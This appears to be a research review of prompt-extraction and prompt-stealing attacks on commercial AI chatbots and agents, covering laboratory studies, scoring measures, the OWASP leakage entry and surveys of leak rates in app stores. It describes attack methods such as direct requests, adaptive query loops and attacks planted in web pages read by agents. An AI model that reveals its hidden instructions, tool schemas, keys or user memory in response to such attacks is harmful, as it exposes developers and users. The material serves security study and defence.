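# Testing extraction attacks on deployed commercial AI agents

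## What extraction attacks target, and how a live product differs from a laboratory copy

An extraction attack is an input that makes an AI system reveal hidden information, such as the instructions a developer wrote for a chatbot, a document the developer uploaded, notes about a user, or passages from the model's training text. In a laboratory, researchers build the target themselves, so they know what it hides and can check whether the output contains it. With a commercial product, they can only type inputs and read what appears on the screen, as any customer can, and they have to work out from that whether anything leaked.

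### The hidden material

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes which words are likely to follow. It writes an answer by repeating that step. The same model can serve a travel company and a bank because each developer supplies its own system prompt, a set of instructions placed before every conversation and normally hidden from the user. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compares the system prompt to the core logic of an ordinary program, and the model to a general-purpose engine that executes it.

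*Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) includes a short example of a system prompt for a stock-control chatbot in a retail warehouse. The prompt names three functions, which look up stock, forecast demand and place an order. When fewer than ten units remain, the model must run the forecast and order more if demand looks high. The prompt also fixes the format of the reply. A competitor with this text could reproduce most of the chatbot's behaviour by giving the prompt to their own model.

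A deployed agent, a public product in which a language model acts through tools, files or other services, needs more hidden text than that. A tool description, or schema, tells the model what a function is called, what it does and which values it needs. A knowledge file is a document, such as a manual or a price list, that a developer uploads for the application to consult. The product searches the file and copies relevant passages into the model's input, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Agent memory is a store of notes that the product carries from one session to the next. All of this reaches the model as text alongside the user's question, so the model can repeat it.

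Companies have different reasons for guarding each of these. The system prompt took work to write, and a rival can easily copy it. It may also contain the safety rules, which an attacker would want to read before trying to get round them. Tool descriptions show what an agent can do and therefore what an intruder might make it do. Yang and colleagues cite a publicly reported flaw in the Windsurf agent, where attackers could use leaked prompt logic to misuse a poorly protected tool for reading web addresses and steal configuration files. A knowledge file may hold the company's private documents. If an agent's memory leaks, the person with the most to lose is often the user whose details it contains.

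Training text is a different kind of target because it is stored in the model's parameters rather than supplied with each query. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) lists earlier attacks that recovered verbatim training passages, some containing personal information, from models in public use.

### What reaches the user

Li and colleagues describe the whole arrangement in one line:

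y = f(LLM(x | θ))

Here x is the query, θ (theta) is the hidden prompt, and LLM(x | θ) is the text the model produces in reply to x, given θ. The function f is everything the product does to that text before the user sees it, and y is what the user receives. An attacker chooses x, observes y and tries to work back to θ. In this formula θ is the system prompt alone. For an agent, θ could reasonably include tool descriptions, retrieved passages and memory too, but retrieved passages and memory change with the query and the user, so there may be no single θ to recover.

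For a simple chatbot such as the one in the warehouse, f does nothing, so the user sees whatever the model writes, including its instructions if it repeats them.

When an agent operates a phone, its model may write several paragraphs of reasoning and a structured command, but the product carries out the command and shows only a tap on a button. Li and colleagues call this a lossy projection because many different texts can produce the same tap, so you can infer little about the underlying instructions from the tap alone. A retrieval system that removes the record of its searches has a similar effect.

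To test how much an attack depends on seeing an agent's reasoning and tool calls, the researchers had a model divide each reply into its reasoning, a record of its tool calls and a final answer, then used a script to delete everything except the answer. The same attack then recovered the hidden prompt less well, especially on a measure that compares whole sentences. They also tested six agents that operate graphical interfaces, two each for phones, web browsers and desktop computers. The attack appeared as visible text on a web page the agent was reading, and the agent could leak information only by typing it. The researchers tried five older attacks on each of the six agents and measured the share of the prompt's structural keywords (function names, special terms and constraints) that each attack recovered. Of the 30 scores, 24 were zero.

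Li and colleagues' new attack recovered between 4% and 77% of those keywords on the same six agents. So a restrictive f made extraction harder but not impossible, and the zeros reflect the limits of the older attacks as much as the agents' resistance. An outside tester who gets nothing back can't tell whether the model refused, a filter deleted the text, or the attack was poor, whereas a researcher who controls f can find out by looking at the raw output.

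### The laboratory copy and the live product

Visible output is only one of the conditions that change when a study moves to a live product.

| Condition | Laboratory copy | Live product |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth (the actual hidden text) | The researcher has it and can compare | Secret, unless the developer confirms it or it becomes public |
| Version | The researcher chooses the model and prompt and records both | The company can change the model, prompt or filters without notice |
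| Visible output | The researcher can log everything and decide what to hide | Only what the product displays |
| Number of queries | As many as the budget allows | Subject to price, rate limits and the risk of losing the account |
| Permission | The researcher owns the set-up | Depends on the terms of service, the law and the company's consent |
| People affected | None, if the prompts and data are invented | Developers and users whose information may appear in an answer |

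The warehouse chatbot shows why the ground truth matters. The best attack recovered every structural keyword in its prompt, a perfect score, but the recovered text also gave the chatbot duties that are not in the original, including regulatory compliance and supplier reliability. A reader with both texts notices these additions at once. On a live product, without the original prompt, they would look exactly like the rest of the text. In the worst case, the whole text is confabulation, plausible text that a model invents and presents as its hidden content.

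Query limits also make attacks harder on a live product than on a laboratory copy. Many automated attacks send a long series of requests, using each answer to improve the next request. Li and colleagues note that such attacks tend to produce bursts of traffic, which a provider can detect and slow down. An attack that succeeds after several hundred attempts on a private copy may never be able to make that many on a commercial service.

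The two settings overlap more than the table suggests. Li and colleagues tested their chatbot attacks on 150 prompts at five levels of complexity, all loaded into GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024 that is now well behind the frontier. The hardest level consists of long prompts from commercial services, some of about 4,000 tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word). Part of this material comes from public collections of leaked prompts, which were obtained through earlier extractions. This doesn't undermine the experiment, because the text the researchers load is the ground truth, but that text may differ from what the commercial services were actually running.

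The main reason to test live products, despite the laboratory's many advantages, is that a copy may lack the real prompt, filters and tools, and the results depend heavily on all of them. In experiments by Li and colleagues, recovery fell steadily as prompts grew from about 100 tokens to more than 4,000. Adding an explicit instruction not to reveal the prompt cut the share of keywords that their best attack recovered from 49.9% to 14.6%. An outsider does not know which of these conditions a given product resembles, and so cannot apply a laboratory figure to it.

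A laboratory experiment also cannot show how common leakage is. Yang and colleagues tested 1,200 public applications for this reason: controlled tests had already established that the attacks can work, but the extent of leakage across real deployments was unknown. *Just Ask* (2026) describes an automated attacker that its developers tried on 41 commercial models. In both studies, the testers had black-box access, which means they could only send inputs and see the visible outputs.

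### Whether a system prompt is a secret at all

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), an influential community of security practitioners known for its ranked lists of software risks, included system prompt leakage in its 2025 list for language-model applications. Researchers, including Yang and colleagues, cite the listing as a sign of how serious the problem is, but the entry itself is more guarded. According to *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, the system prompt "should not be considered a secret", and developers should not use it as a security control.

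OWASP argues that if a leaked prompt contains a password or the rules on who may do what, the mistake was putting the password there or relying on a language model to enforce the rules. Attackers can persuade a model to ignore its instructions, and no training guarantees that it will follow them. In OWASP's example, a bank's chatbot prompt states a daily transaction limit of $5,000. A customer who learns the figure gains very little if the bank's own servers enforce the limit, but if only the prompt enforces it, the bank has a problem even if the prompt never leaks. OWASP also notes that attackers can work out many of the restrictions by using the product and seeing what it refuses. It recommends keeping sensitive data out of the prompt and enforcing permissions in separate systems that are predictable and auditable.

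OWASP (2026) published a new edition of the list in August 2026. The entry is now called "hidden context exposure" and covers any hidden operational text, according to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, a post by the security vendor Invicti. *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, an SC Media article produced in partnership with OWASP, names developer instructions, tool schemas and policy information alongside system prompts, and repeats the advice to assume that outsiders can discover all of it. When OWASP (2026) announced the edition, Steve Wilson, who founded the list, similarly advised assuming that AI will sometimes be fooled and putting enforceable controls around what it can access and do.

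OWASP's advice is hard to fault as security engineering, but it changes what a study of leakage should count. A leakage rate is the share of tested systems that count as having revealed their hidden text under a stated rule. If all developers had followed the advice, a high rate would be of little interest to a security team, but not all of them have. Of the 1,064 applications that leaked in the survey by Yang and colleagues, 1.6% (about 17) exposed access secrets such as keys to outside services, 2.9% exposed personal details of the developer, in some cases a home address, and 4.7% exposed content from a knowledge base. One of those that exposed access secrets was a popular travel planner whose prompt contained a working key to a mapping service. These percentages are small, but they measure the harm that concerns OWASP far more directly than the overall leakage rate does.

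OWASP's argument also does not remove the commercial reason to keep a prompt secret, since a company may accept that its prompt protects nothing and still object to a rival copying it. Companies disagree about how serious such leaks are. When Yang and colleagues reported their findings, Alibaba and Baidu classed the leaks as medium-severity vulnerabilities, while the other four platforms acknowledged the reports without assigning a formal rating.

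The view that disclosure itself does little damage is harder to defend for tool descriptions. SecureFlag's *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM*, a training vendor's guide to the 2026 entry, describes an attacker who obtains only an agent's tool schemas. No password has leaked and no rule has been broken, but the attacker now knows which functions to target and which values they accept.

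Li and colleagues tried to measure how much such knowledge helps an attacker by following extraction with a prompt injection, an attack that gets a model to obey the attacker's instructions in place of the developer's. The injection worked on their chatbot 13.33% of the time without an extracted prompt and 76.67% of the time with the prompt from their best extraction method. However, the injected instruction was worded differently in the two conditions, so the extracted prompt may not explain the whole increase. One of the older extraction methods recovered on average only 0.34% of the structural keywords, yet adding its output still raised the success rate to 40.67%. Li and colleagues interpret this as a sign that a follow-on attack needs only the critical constraints and tolerates a good deal of noise. It seems at least as likely that the new wording caused part of the increase. Testing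 the new wording with the extracted prompt and again with an unrelated text of the same length would separate the two effects.

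## Controlled experiments with known hidden text

Researchers who choose the hidden text themselves can measure in many ways how closely an extraction matches it. The choice of measure matters because the same output can count as a complete leak under one measure and a failure under another.

### How to score an extracted text

The strictest measure is exact match, which counts an extraction only if it reproduces the hidden text character for character. Models often add an opening line or number the sentences, so a complete leak can fail this test. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023), in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, therefore used a substring match, which requires every sentence of the prompt to appear word for word somewhere in the extracted text. Because a changed capital letter or an extra space still makes this test miss a leak, they also counted a prompt as leaked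 if its longest common subsequence with the extracted text, meaning the longest series of tokens that appears in both in the same order, with gaps allowed, covered at least 90% of the prompt's tokens.

They attacked 11 models loaded with prompts from three public sources and applied both rules to the same outputs. On Llama-2-chat-7B, a small open model from Meta, 14.4% of 153 role-play prompts leaked under the sentence rule and 76.5% under the 90% rule, so a leakage rate means very little unless you know which rule produced it.

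Edit distance is more graded. It is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. Work on training text uses a distance limit of this general kind to decide what counts as a copy. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) splits a training passage into an opening and a continuation, then has the model continue the opening n times. The passage counts as extractable if

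Pr(at least one of the n outputs lies within distance ε of the true continuation) ≥ p

With ε at zero, only perfect copies count. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) raises ε from zero to five for three sizes of the open model OLMo 2, and finds that the chance of a near copy is often well above the chance of a perfect one. The same procedure gave rates close to zero on passages not in the training data, which is good evidence that the extra matches under the looser limit weren't just lucky guesses.

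Li and colleagues report no such control in their work on system prompts, but they show that some measures can go badly wrong. In one example, the hidden instruction tells an agent to access the user's calendar, identify upcoming meetings and summarize scheduled events. They compare it with two possible extractions. One copies the wording but tells the agent to refuse each of the three actions. The other, written with markup tags, asks the agent to retrieve future appointments and write a short overview of the schedule.

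| Measure | Reversed instruction | Faithful restatement |
|---|---|---|
| Whole sentence present word for word | No | No |
| Target words in the longest common subsequence | 20 of 21 | 4 of 21 |
| Edit distance in words (lower is closer) | 7 | 19 |
| BLEU | 59.11 | 2.54 |
| ROUGE-L | 84.00 | 27.27 |
| METEOR | 93.79 | 25.30 |
| BERTScore | 96.72 | 86.53 |

Li and colleagues report the scores in the last four rows. The scores in the first three rows come from applying the definitions to the words of each text, without the tags. The reversed instruction passes the 90% rule, so it would count as a successful extraction in a study using that rule.

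BLEU began as a way to grade machine translation. It depends on how many short runs of tokens in the candidate also occur in the target:

BLEU = (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^¼

Here p₁ is the share of the candidate's single tokens that match, p₂ the share of its pairs, and so on up to runs of four. A further factor penalises candidates shorter than the target, but it does not affect the reversed instruction's score. Counting punctuation, the reversed instruction matches on 24 of 31 single tokens, 20 of 30 pairs, 16 of 29 triples and 12 of 28 runs of four, which gives a score of 0.591. The added refusals split the copied sentence into four long stretches, each of which still contains many matches. The restatement uses different words, so it has almost no matches.

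ROUGE-L, as used here, is twice the length of the longest common subsequence divided by the combined length of the two texts. If "user's" counts as two words, the score is 2 × 21 / (22 + 28), or 0.84. METEOR also gives credit for synonyms and shared word stems. BERTScore compares words using vectors, which are lists of numbers that a language model produces to represent meaning. METEOR and BERTScore both still score the reversal higher than the restatement.

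Li and colleagues put more trust in sentence similarity, which uses a model to turn each whole text into a vector and bases the score on the angle between the two vectors. They don't report this score for the calendar example, and their results for the warehouse chatbot give some reason to doubt the measure. One older attack returned only a blank stock report, which marked the product code and stock level as not available and asked for the code. It scored 82.91 out of 100, while the best attack, which recovered all three functions and the reordering rule, scored 85.24. The blank report probably scored so high because it uses the tags that the prompt prescribes for every reply, and any customer who asked the chatbot a question would have seen those tags.

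Failed extractions also score well above zero on sentence similarity. When the researchers asked six screen-operating agents for their prompts, similarity ranged from 52.60 to 62.86, although the replies contained none of the prompts' structural keywords. The result printed for one agent only repeats the researchers' own standing instruction. *The Prompt Stealing Fallacy*, which covers prompts for image generators, also criticises measures that rely on semantic similarity alone.

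Li and colleagues instead propose structural keyword recall, the share of the prompt's key terms found in the extracted text. A language model lists these terms from the true prompt. This measure separates the two warehouse results much better, with 42.85 for the blank report and 100 for the best attack. But it does not penalize invented material, and a text can keep every keyword while reversing what the prompt says about them. For the calendar instruction, a plausible list would be "calendar", "upcoming meetings" and "scheduled events", and the reversed instruction contains all three. Unless the list also records that the agent is allowed to do these things, keyword recall would probably make the same mistake as BLEU.

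The choice of measure also changes which attack looks strongest. These are average scores from the chatbot tests by Li and colleagues, whose own attack is called ExtraHerO:

| Attack | BLEU | Sentence similarity | Keyword recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 11.31 | 49.82 | 16.53 |
| Continuing from the prompt's opening | 11.32 | 60.90 | 19.96 |
| output2prompt | 0.19 | 41.01 | 0.34 |
| PRSA | 0.68 | 62.57 | 4.79 |
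| T-GPS | 1.22 | 58.53 | 10.38 |
| ExtraHerO | 5.03 | 75.07 | 30.89 |

On BLEU, the two simplest attacks score more than twice as high as ExtraHerO. PRSA comes second on sentence similarity and fifth on keyword recall. Scores also vary widely between prompts. For the direct request, keyword recall has a mean of 16.53 and a standard deviation of 29.36, as you would expect if the attack recovered a few prompts almost in full and most not at all. ExtraHerO tends to recover the gist of many prompts in different words, so a company worried about verbatim copying might reasonably fear the direct request more.

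### Longer prompts, hidden output and agents

The study by Li and colleagues uses five levels of prompt complexity, adding components step by step. The simplest prompts describe a persona in about 100 tokens. Prompts of about 250 tokens add either a reply format or tools, and those of about 500 tokens combine format, tools and multi-step logic. Prompts of about 600 tokens add defences, including reminders and decoy text. The top level is the commercial prompts. The steady fall in recovery from level to level was observed in a pilot test with a single simple attack.

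Prompt length and structure grow together, so it is hard to tell which part of the added complexity caused the fall. The step that adds defences is the least confounded by length, since it adds only about 100 tokens. The origin of the prompts also changes at the top level. GPT-4o wrote the synthetic prompts and was also the model under attack, and it may reproduce its own phrasing more easily than someone else's. Human-written prompts of the same length and structure would test that.

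The leaked prompts at the top level are a further weakness because they may be unverified. If a model invented a passage during the original leak, that passage is now part of the ground truth, and a second model might well invent something similar and get credit for recovering it. Public leak collections also omit any prompt that nobody managed to extract.

The drop in recovery when a script hid the reasoning and tool records is easier to interpret because the attacker saw the same kind of reply, only less of it.

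The two preferred measures often diverge on the six agents. ExtraHerO scored 82.49 on sentence similarity against MobileAgent and 82.50 against AppAgent, both of which operate phones, but its keyword recall was 76.92 against MobileAgent and 33.33 against AppAgent. Against SeeAct, a web agent, it scored 77.98 on similarity and only 4.00 on keyword recall. Li and colleagues attribute this to SeeAct's very wordy tool descriptions, which are much longer than the short text the attack recovered.

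They also gave the extracted prompts to copies of the agents and checked whether the copies chose the same actions as the original agents on web-browsing tasks from the Mind2Web collection. Copies built from the older attacks' output often produced similar-sounding text, but most failed to choose the same actions. Only ExtraHerO's copies matched the originals to any substantial degree. This is probably the most relevant measure for a company worried about imitation, and it avoids the question of how to compare wording.

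The agent tests favour the attacker in one way, because the attack immediately continued in a new session if an agent refused or abandoned the task. A commercial provider might notice a run of refusals and close the account.

### LeakBench and the missing success signal

Yang and colleagues could not compare defences on the 1,200 public applications they surveyed, so they built LeakBench, a test set that they fully control. It has 50 system prompts from public collections and 200 attack queries for each of three open models (Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B). It also has about 5,000 ordinary queries to check that a defended chatbot still does its job. All three models are small and well behind current commercial systems.

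The main leakage measure is a rating from 1 to 10 by OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which is given both the true prompt and the output. A similar rating measures how useful the replies to ordinary queries are. On Llama-3.1-8B, four defences that add text to the prompt scored between 5.63 and 7.09 on leakage and above 7 on usefulness. Two defences that replace the readable prompt with learned numbers scored about 1.1 on leakage, but their usefulness fell to 5.34 and 4.36. AREA, which keeps the prompt and adds a defensive instruction followed by eight trainable vectors, scored 1.40 on leakage and 7.13 on usefulness. The main comparison has no undefended score, so it ranks the defences without showing how much leakage each one removed. The same team designed both the benchmark and AREA, so an independent test would be welcome.

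Then they attacked AREA with a program that adapted its queries over 100 rounds. In each round, GPT-4.1 studied the earlier queries and replies and wrote five new attack queries, for 500 attempts in total. Since a real attacker can't see the true prompt, a second model judged from the reply alone whether it looked like a leak, and the program built on the queries with the highest ratings. Under this attack, leakage from AREA rose slightly and unevenly but stayed fairly low.

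The researchers then used the true prompt to select the best attempts from the same pool. By round 90, the similarity score of the selected outputs had reached about 0.67, where 1 means identical. AREA's average on the ordinary LeakBench queries was 0.13. Most of the leaked material was paraphrase or high-level restatement, and GPT-4.1's leakage rating stayed moderate.

Part of that rise comes simply from making more attempts, since the best of 500 can't be worse than the best of the first 50, even if the attacker learns nothing. Comparing a best attempt with an average is also unfair, but the two selection methods can be compared directly because they choose from the same replies. The attacker had already obtained outputs much closer to the hidden prompt than the ones it chose, but had no reliable way to recognise them.

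Anyone attacking a live product is in this position. An attacker can usually tell whether a jailbreak, an attack that gets a model to produce forbidden content, has worked by reading the answer. With prompt extraction, an invented reply can look like a real leak. This uncertainty gives the company some protection, though perhaps less than it seems, because an attacker can keep all 500 replies and later test any passwords they contain. A researcher testing a live product has the same difficulty, and may overlook a real leak or report an invented one.

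Yang and colleagues call selection with the true prompt an upper bound, but this applies only to attempts that already exist, because the true prompt was not used to write new queries. To test a reliable signal during the search itself, they let the attacker practise on ten prompts it could read, scoring each attempt against the real text. Leakage on those ten became almost complete. When they tried the best queries on ten unseen prompts, leakage remained high without a defence but was much lower with AREA. Practice on a private copy can therefore produce good attack queries for an undefended product, but the attacker still has to judge whether the responses match the hidden prompt.

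Changing AREA's settings to favour secrecy over usefulness recovered much of the lost protection. However, the researchers found these settings after seeing the attack, and an attacker could adapt again.

### Inferring prompts that real users wrote

Prompt stealing attacks try to work out a hidden prompt from an ordinary answer it produced, without asking for the prompt itself. In *On the Effectiveness of Prompt Stealing Attacks on In-The-Wild Prompts*, a 2025 study led by the CISPA research centre, Tan, Shen and colleagues examined whether such attacks work on prompts that real people had written and shared online.

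Earlier tests mostly used academic datasets full of short requests, such as a question about the three primary colours. Prompts in one of those datasets average 14 words, while the 15,140 prompts from real users average 77 and often specify a role, an audience, a tone and a layout. Tan and colleagues ran three existing attacks on a sample of 421, using GPT-3.5 both to produce the answers and to guess the prompts. The recovered prompts scored between 0.157 and 0.207 on METEOR, which here runs from 0 to 1, and all scored about 0.86 on BERTScore.

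An example from the study shows how both numbers can be right. The original prompt is a detailed brief for a five-minute comedy routine about Putin, addressed to Russians tired of his propaganda, with instructions about cultural references and recent news. The recovered prompt is one line asking for a comedy routine that makes fun of Putin and Russian politics. Its BERTScore is 0.881, although it leaves out nearly all of the original's detail.

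The attacks failed for different reasons. In the simplest, the attacker asks a model what prompt would lead to the answer, without telling it to look for details. DORY takes its keywords from a single key sentence in the answer, which works for a short question but misses most of a long brief. It also needs the probability of each word in the answer, which an outsider usually can't get. PRSA relies on prompts in the same category sharing a style and structure, but the real prompts varied too much.

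*PRSA*, which introduced the last of these attacks, reports much better results. The attack was aimed at real prompt services from the start, so the weak scores can't all come from methods built on academic data. Tan and colleagues had to adjust one of PRSA's thresholds for their prompts. They were also developing a rival attack, as were Li and colleagues, in whose tests PRSA scored 4.79 on keyword recall. Both teams may therefore not have got the best out of PRSA. The measures differ too, since *PRSA* emphasises whether a stolen prompt reproduces the original function.

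Tan and colleagues' own attack, T-GPS, runs a draft prompt, compares the answer with the original one and revises the draft. This raised the METEOR score for the recovered prompts to 0.253, and for the answers they produce from 0.323 to 0.440. With GPT-4-turbo as the attacker, the score for answers rose to 0.586 but the score for prompts only to 0.260, so a better model could imitate the product more closely without getting much closer to its instructions.

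The researchers think this limit is fundamental, because which details the prompt required and which the model added can't be determined from an answer. The prompt T-GPS reconstructed for a chatbot acting as a Catholic priest included a reminder of God's infinite mercy, which was in the chatbot's answer but not in the original prompt.

The test conditions also favored the attacker. The team excluded prompts with blanks for the user to fill in and prompts longer than the answers they produced. An agent's system prompt may be thousands of tokens long while its visible reply is a sentence or a click, so it would often be excluded.

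Prompt stealing has one advantage over asking for the prompt, which is that an instruction not to reveal the prompt doesn't seem to weaken it. When Li and colleagues added such an instruction, keyword recall fell sharply for ExtraHerO and the direct request but rose from 5.36 to 7.42 for PRSA, though the increase may be noise. It makes sense that PRSA's recall didn't fall, because an attack that asks only ordinary questions gives the model nothing to refuse.

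### Causes and frequencies

That defence test shows the main strength of a controlled experiment. The researchers changed only one thing, so they could attribute the difference to it. With access to a model's internals, researchers can also look for the mechanism behind the difference.

Yang and colleagues did this by measuring attention, the weight a model gives to each earlier token when it produces the next one. They calculated

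DAR = A_def / (A_def + A_adv)

where A_def is the average attention on the developer's defensive instruction and A_adv is the average attention on the attacker's query. They combined ten system prompts with 200 attack queries and 100 defensive instructions, making 200,000 cases for each of the three models. Successful attacks tended to have a lower ratio, often from the first token of the reply. This alone is a correlation, but AREA provides a test of it, because its training shifts attention back to the defensive instruction. When the researchers removed that part of the training, leakage rose. Removing the part that trains the model to refuse did slightly more damage, so attention seems to be one cause among several. Nobody could run this experiment on a commercial product from the outside.

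Comparisons within one experiment are also more reliable than its absolute figures. ExtraHerO's average keyword recall on chatbots is 30.89 in the main results, 49.90 in the undefended half of the defence test and 21.47 in a test of its components, presumably because the sets of prompts differed. A reader can use any of the three experiments to see which attack did best, but can't tell which figure reflects how much an average chatbot leaks.

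The early results from Zhang and colleagues show why testing more laboratory prompts would not establish how common leakage is in deployed products. Under the sentence rule, Llama-2-chat-7B leaked 84.0% of the prompts from one source, 35.4% from another and 14.4% from the third. The reported average of 44.6% gives each source equal weight. A different mix could produce any average between 14.4% and 84.0%, and the experiment doesn't show which mix resembles the products people use. Researchers have to sample those products to measure how often they leak.

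## Surveys of applications in public stores

Several companies run public stores where anyone can publish an application built on a language model. In OpenAI's GPT Store, for example, a developer writes a system prompt, adds any knowledge files or tools the application needs, and publishes the result as a custom GPT. *A First Look at GPT Apps* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that developers had made more than three million of these applications by January 2024, when the store opened, and that they could publish one without any review. Because a store's applications share one chat interface, a researcher can test thousands of real products with a single script.

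### Six platforms and 1,200 applications

In the broadest of these surveys, which appeared in June 2026, Yang and colleagues took 200 applications from each of six platforms: OpenAI's GPT Store, Quora's Poe, ByteDance's Coze, Alibaba's Tongyi Agent Platform, Baidu AgentBuilder and Tencent Yuanqi. They used stratified sampling, dividing the applications into groups and sampling from each group, so that each set of 200 would cover different functions, categories and levels of popularity.

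A script sent each application a set of attack queries that the researchers had collected from public security communities. It sent each query ten times because a language model chooses its words partly at random and may refuse a request on one attempt but comply on the next.

The real prompts were secret, so the researchers needed a rule for deciding what counted as a leak. If a developer had published contact details, they asked the developer whether the extracted text was the system prompt. Otherwise, the same query had to produce a suspected prompt with a consistent meaning in at least 7 of 10 repeats. Two researchers then read the logs separately, and the application counted as leaking only if both agreed. This rule excludes inventions that appear only once, but consistent text could still be false.

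By this rule, 1,064 of the 1,200 applications leaked, or 88.7%.

| Platform | Leaking applications out of 200 | Leakage rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 178 | 89.0% |
| B | 181 | 90.5% |
| C | 186 | 93.0% |
| D | 162 | 81.0% |
| E | 170 | 85.0% |
| F | 187 | 93.5% |

With random samples of this size, chance alone could move each rate by roughly three to five percentage points in either direction. That could explain the difference between A and B, but is unlikely to explain the larger difference between D and F. The larger difference could come from the underlying model, the platform's filters or the kind of developer each platform attracts, and the survey can't separate these causes.

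The totals combine leaks that developers confirmed with leaks that passed the consistency rule. Yang and colleagues contacted 368 developers. Even if all of them had confirmed a leak, about 700 of the 1,064 cases would still depend on the consistency rule, unless some developers owned several of the applications.

### What leaked, and from whom

All the leaked prompts contained the application's main instructions, in enough detail for someone to rebuild its functions. Much smaller numbers contained something more sensitive:

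| Content of the leaked prompt | Share of leaking applications | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Workflow details, such as tool calls and their parameters | 5.1% | 54 |
| Text from the knowledge base | 4.7% | 50 |
| Developer's personal details | 2.9% | 31 |
| Access secrets | 1.6% | 17 |
| Sensitive internal instructions | 0.8% | 9 |

Access secrets include private web addresses and system identifiers as well as keys, so fewer than 17 applications may have exposed a working key. The internal instructions came mainly from platform A and contained proprietary rules for resisting jailbreaks and prompt injection. These rules belong to the underlying model, so a leak matters beyond the application that exposed them.

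About 52% of the leaking applications, or roughly 553, had a prompt that told the model not to reveal its instructions. The researchers couldn't read the prompts of the 136 applications that didn't leak, so the exact leak rate among applications with such an instruction is unknown. It was at least about 80%, because even if all 136 had one, 553 of the 689 applications with the instruction would have leaked.

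The survey's result seems to conflict with the laboratory test by Li and colleagues, in which a similar instruction sharply reduced keyword recall, but the two used different measures. Li and colleagues measured how much of a prompt an attack recovers on average, whereas the survey counted whether any query in a collection worked. A defence that stops nine queries out of ten greatly reduces average recovery, but the survey would still count the extraction as successful.

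### Earlier surveys and what they counted

An older and much smaller survey made the problem widely known. In *Assessing Prompt Injection Risks in 200+ Custom GPTs*, Yu, Shu and colleagues (2023) tested 16 custom GPTs made by OpenAI and 200 by other developers, sampled from an online directory. They allowed up to three attempts on each and counted a success if any attempt produced the information they wanted. Some replies contained only the standard opening of a system prompt, and another attempt then produced the rest. They extracted 210 of 216 prompts, or 97.2%.

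All 120 GPTs with a code interpreter, a tool that lets the model write and run programs, leaked their system prompts, as did 90 of the 96 without one. In a further test, four of the researchers attacked GPTs carrying a popular defensive prompt, with ten attempts each. All four obtained the system prompt when the code interpreter was on, but only one did when it was off. Yu and colleagues write in their main text that the four got past the defences in every case, which is inconsistent with these results.

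Zhang and colleagues ran a much larger survey in February 2024. They selected the 10,000 GPTs with the most conversations, of which 7,706 were still public. Their first direct query extracted 87.4% of the system prompts. They repeated it on the GPTs whose prompts it had not extracted, then asked the remaining ones, in three languages, how to build an identical GPT. These further queries raised the total only to 89.8%.

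*An Empirical Study on the Security Vulnerabilities of GPTs* (Wu, Wu and Zheng, December 2025) tested the top-ranked GPTs in each category of the store. An attack counted as successful if the GPT output its prompt as instructed, and the study reported only results that stayed consistent over several trials. One basic query succeeded on 77 of 96 GPTs (80.2%). All of OpenAI's own GPTs leaked their prompts, compared with two-thirds of those in the writing category. This may be because OpenAI never tried to hide the prompts of its own examples.

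*PRSA*, presented at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025, describes a prompt stealing attack. The attack needs to be interpreted differently because it produces a substitute for the prompt, not a leaked copy. Several of the researchers later worked on the 2026 survey.

The first test of the attack used 360 prompts bought from PromptBase, a marketplace where people sell prompts and show one sample output as an advertisement. Half were written for GPT-3.5 and half for GPT-4. Buying the prompts provided the ground truth that most surveys of live products lack. Each substitute prompt was scored by running it and the original on the same inputs and comparing the outputs in meaning, grammar and structure. Each score is roughly a ratio, in which 1 means that the substitute's outputs resemble the original's as closely as the original's outputs resemble each other. The attack counted as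 successful if the substitute scored at least 0.75 on meaning, 0.75 on grammar and 0.9 on structure.

By this definition, the attack succeeded on 46.1% of the GPT-4 prompts and 31.7% of the GPT-3.5 prompts. The abstract gives only the higher figure; the combined rate is about 39%. A successful attack cost on average between 1.3% and 12.3% of a prompt's price, so copying could be profitable even if most attempts failed.

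The researchers then attacked 100 popular GPTs described as protected against prompt leakage, and succeeded on 52%. One of them was Math, an educational application with over a million conversations. The attack uncovered a hidden feature in which typing the number 4 in calculator mode starts a story told in pictures made of text characters. The developers of Math confirmed the stolen prompt. This is good evidence that the method can recover real details in at least one case, but the 52% figure measures successful imitation, and a substitute could pass all three thresholds without sharing a sentence with the original.

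| Survey | Targets | Attempts | What counted as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | 216 custom GPTs | Up to three | Desired information obtained at least once | 97.2% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 7,706 popular GPTs | Direct query, one repeat, then a request in three languages | Prompt obtained at any stage | 89.8% |
| *PRSA*, marketplace | 180 GPT-4 prompts | Inference from one sample output | Substitute produces similar outputs | 46.1% |
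| *PRSA*, application store | 100 popular GPTs that claimed protection | Inference from ordinary use | Substitute produces similar outputs | 52% |
| Wu and colleagues | 96 top-ranked GPTs | One basic query, with consistent results over several trials | GPT outputs its prompt as instructed | 80.2% |
| Yang and colleagues | 1,200 applications on six platforms | Ten per query | Developer confirms, or 7 of 10 outputs agree and two reviewers accept | 88.7% |

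### What the repeat rule does to the rate

The table's leakage figures for 2023 (97.2%) and 2026 (88.7%) come from very different rules, so they aren't evidence that leakage fell.

Suppose an application leaks with probability p on each attempt, independently of the other attempts. The probability of at least k leaks in n attempts is

P = Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from k to n

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n attempts leak. For one leak in three attempts, this simplifies to 1 − (1 − p)³. If p is 0.5, the result is 1 − 0.125, or 87.5%. For seven leaks in ten, 176 of the 1,024 equally likely sequences qualify, which is only 17.2%.

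| Chance of a leak on each attempt | At least 1 in 3 | At least 7 in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 65.7% | 1.1% |
| 0.5 | 87.5% | 17.2% |
| 0.8 | 99.2% | 87.9% |
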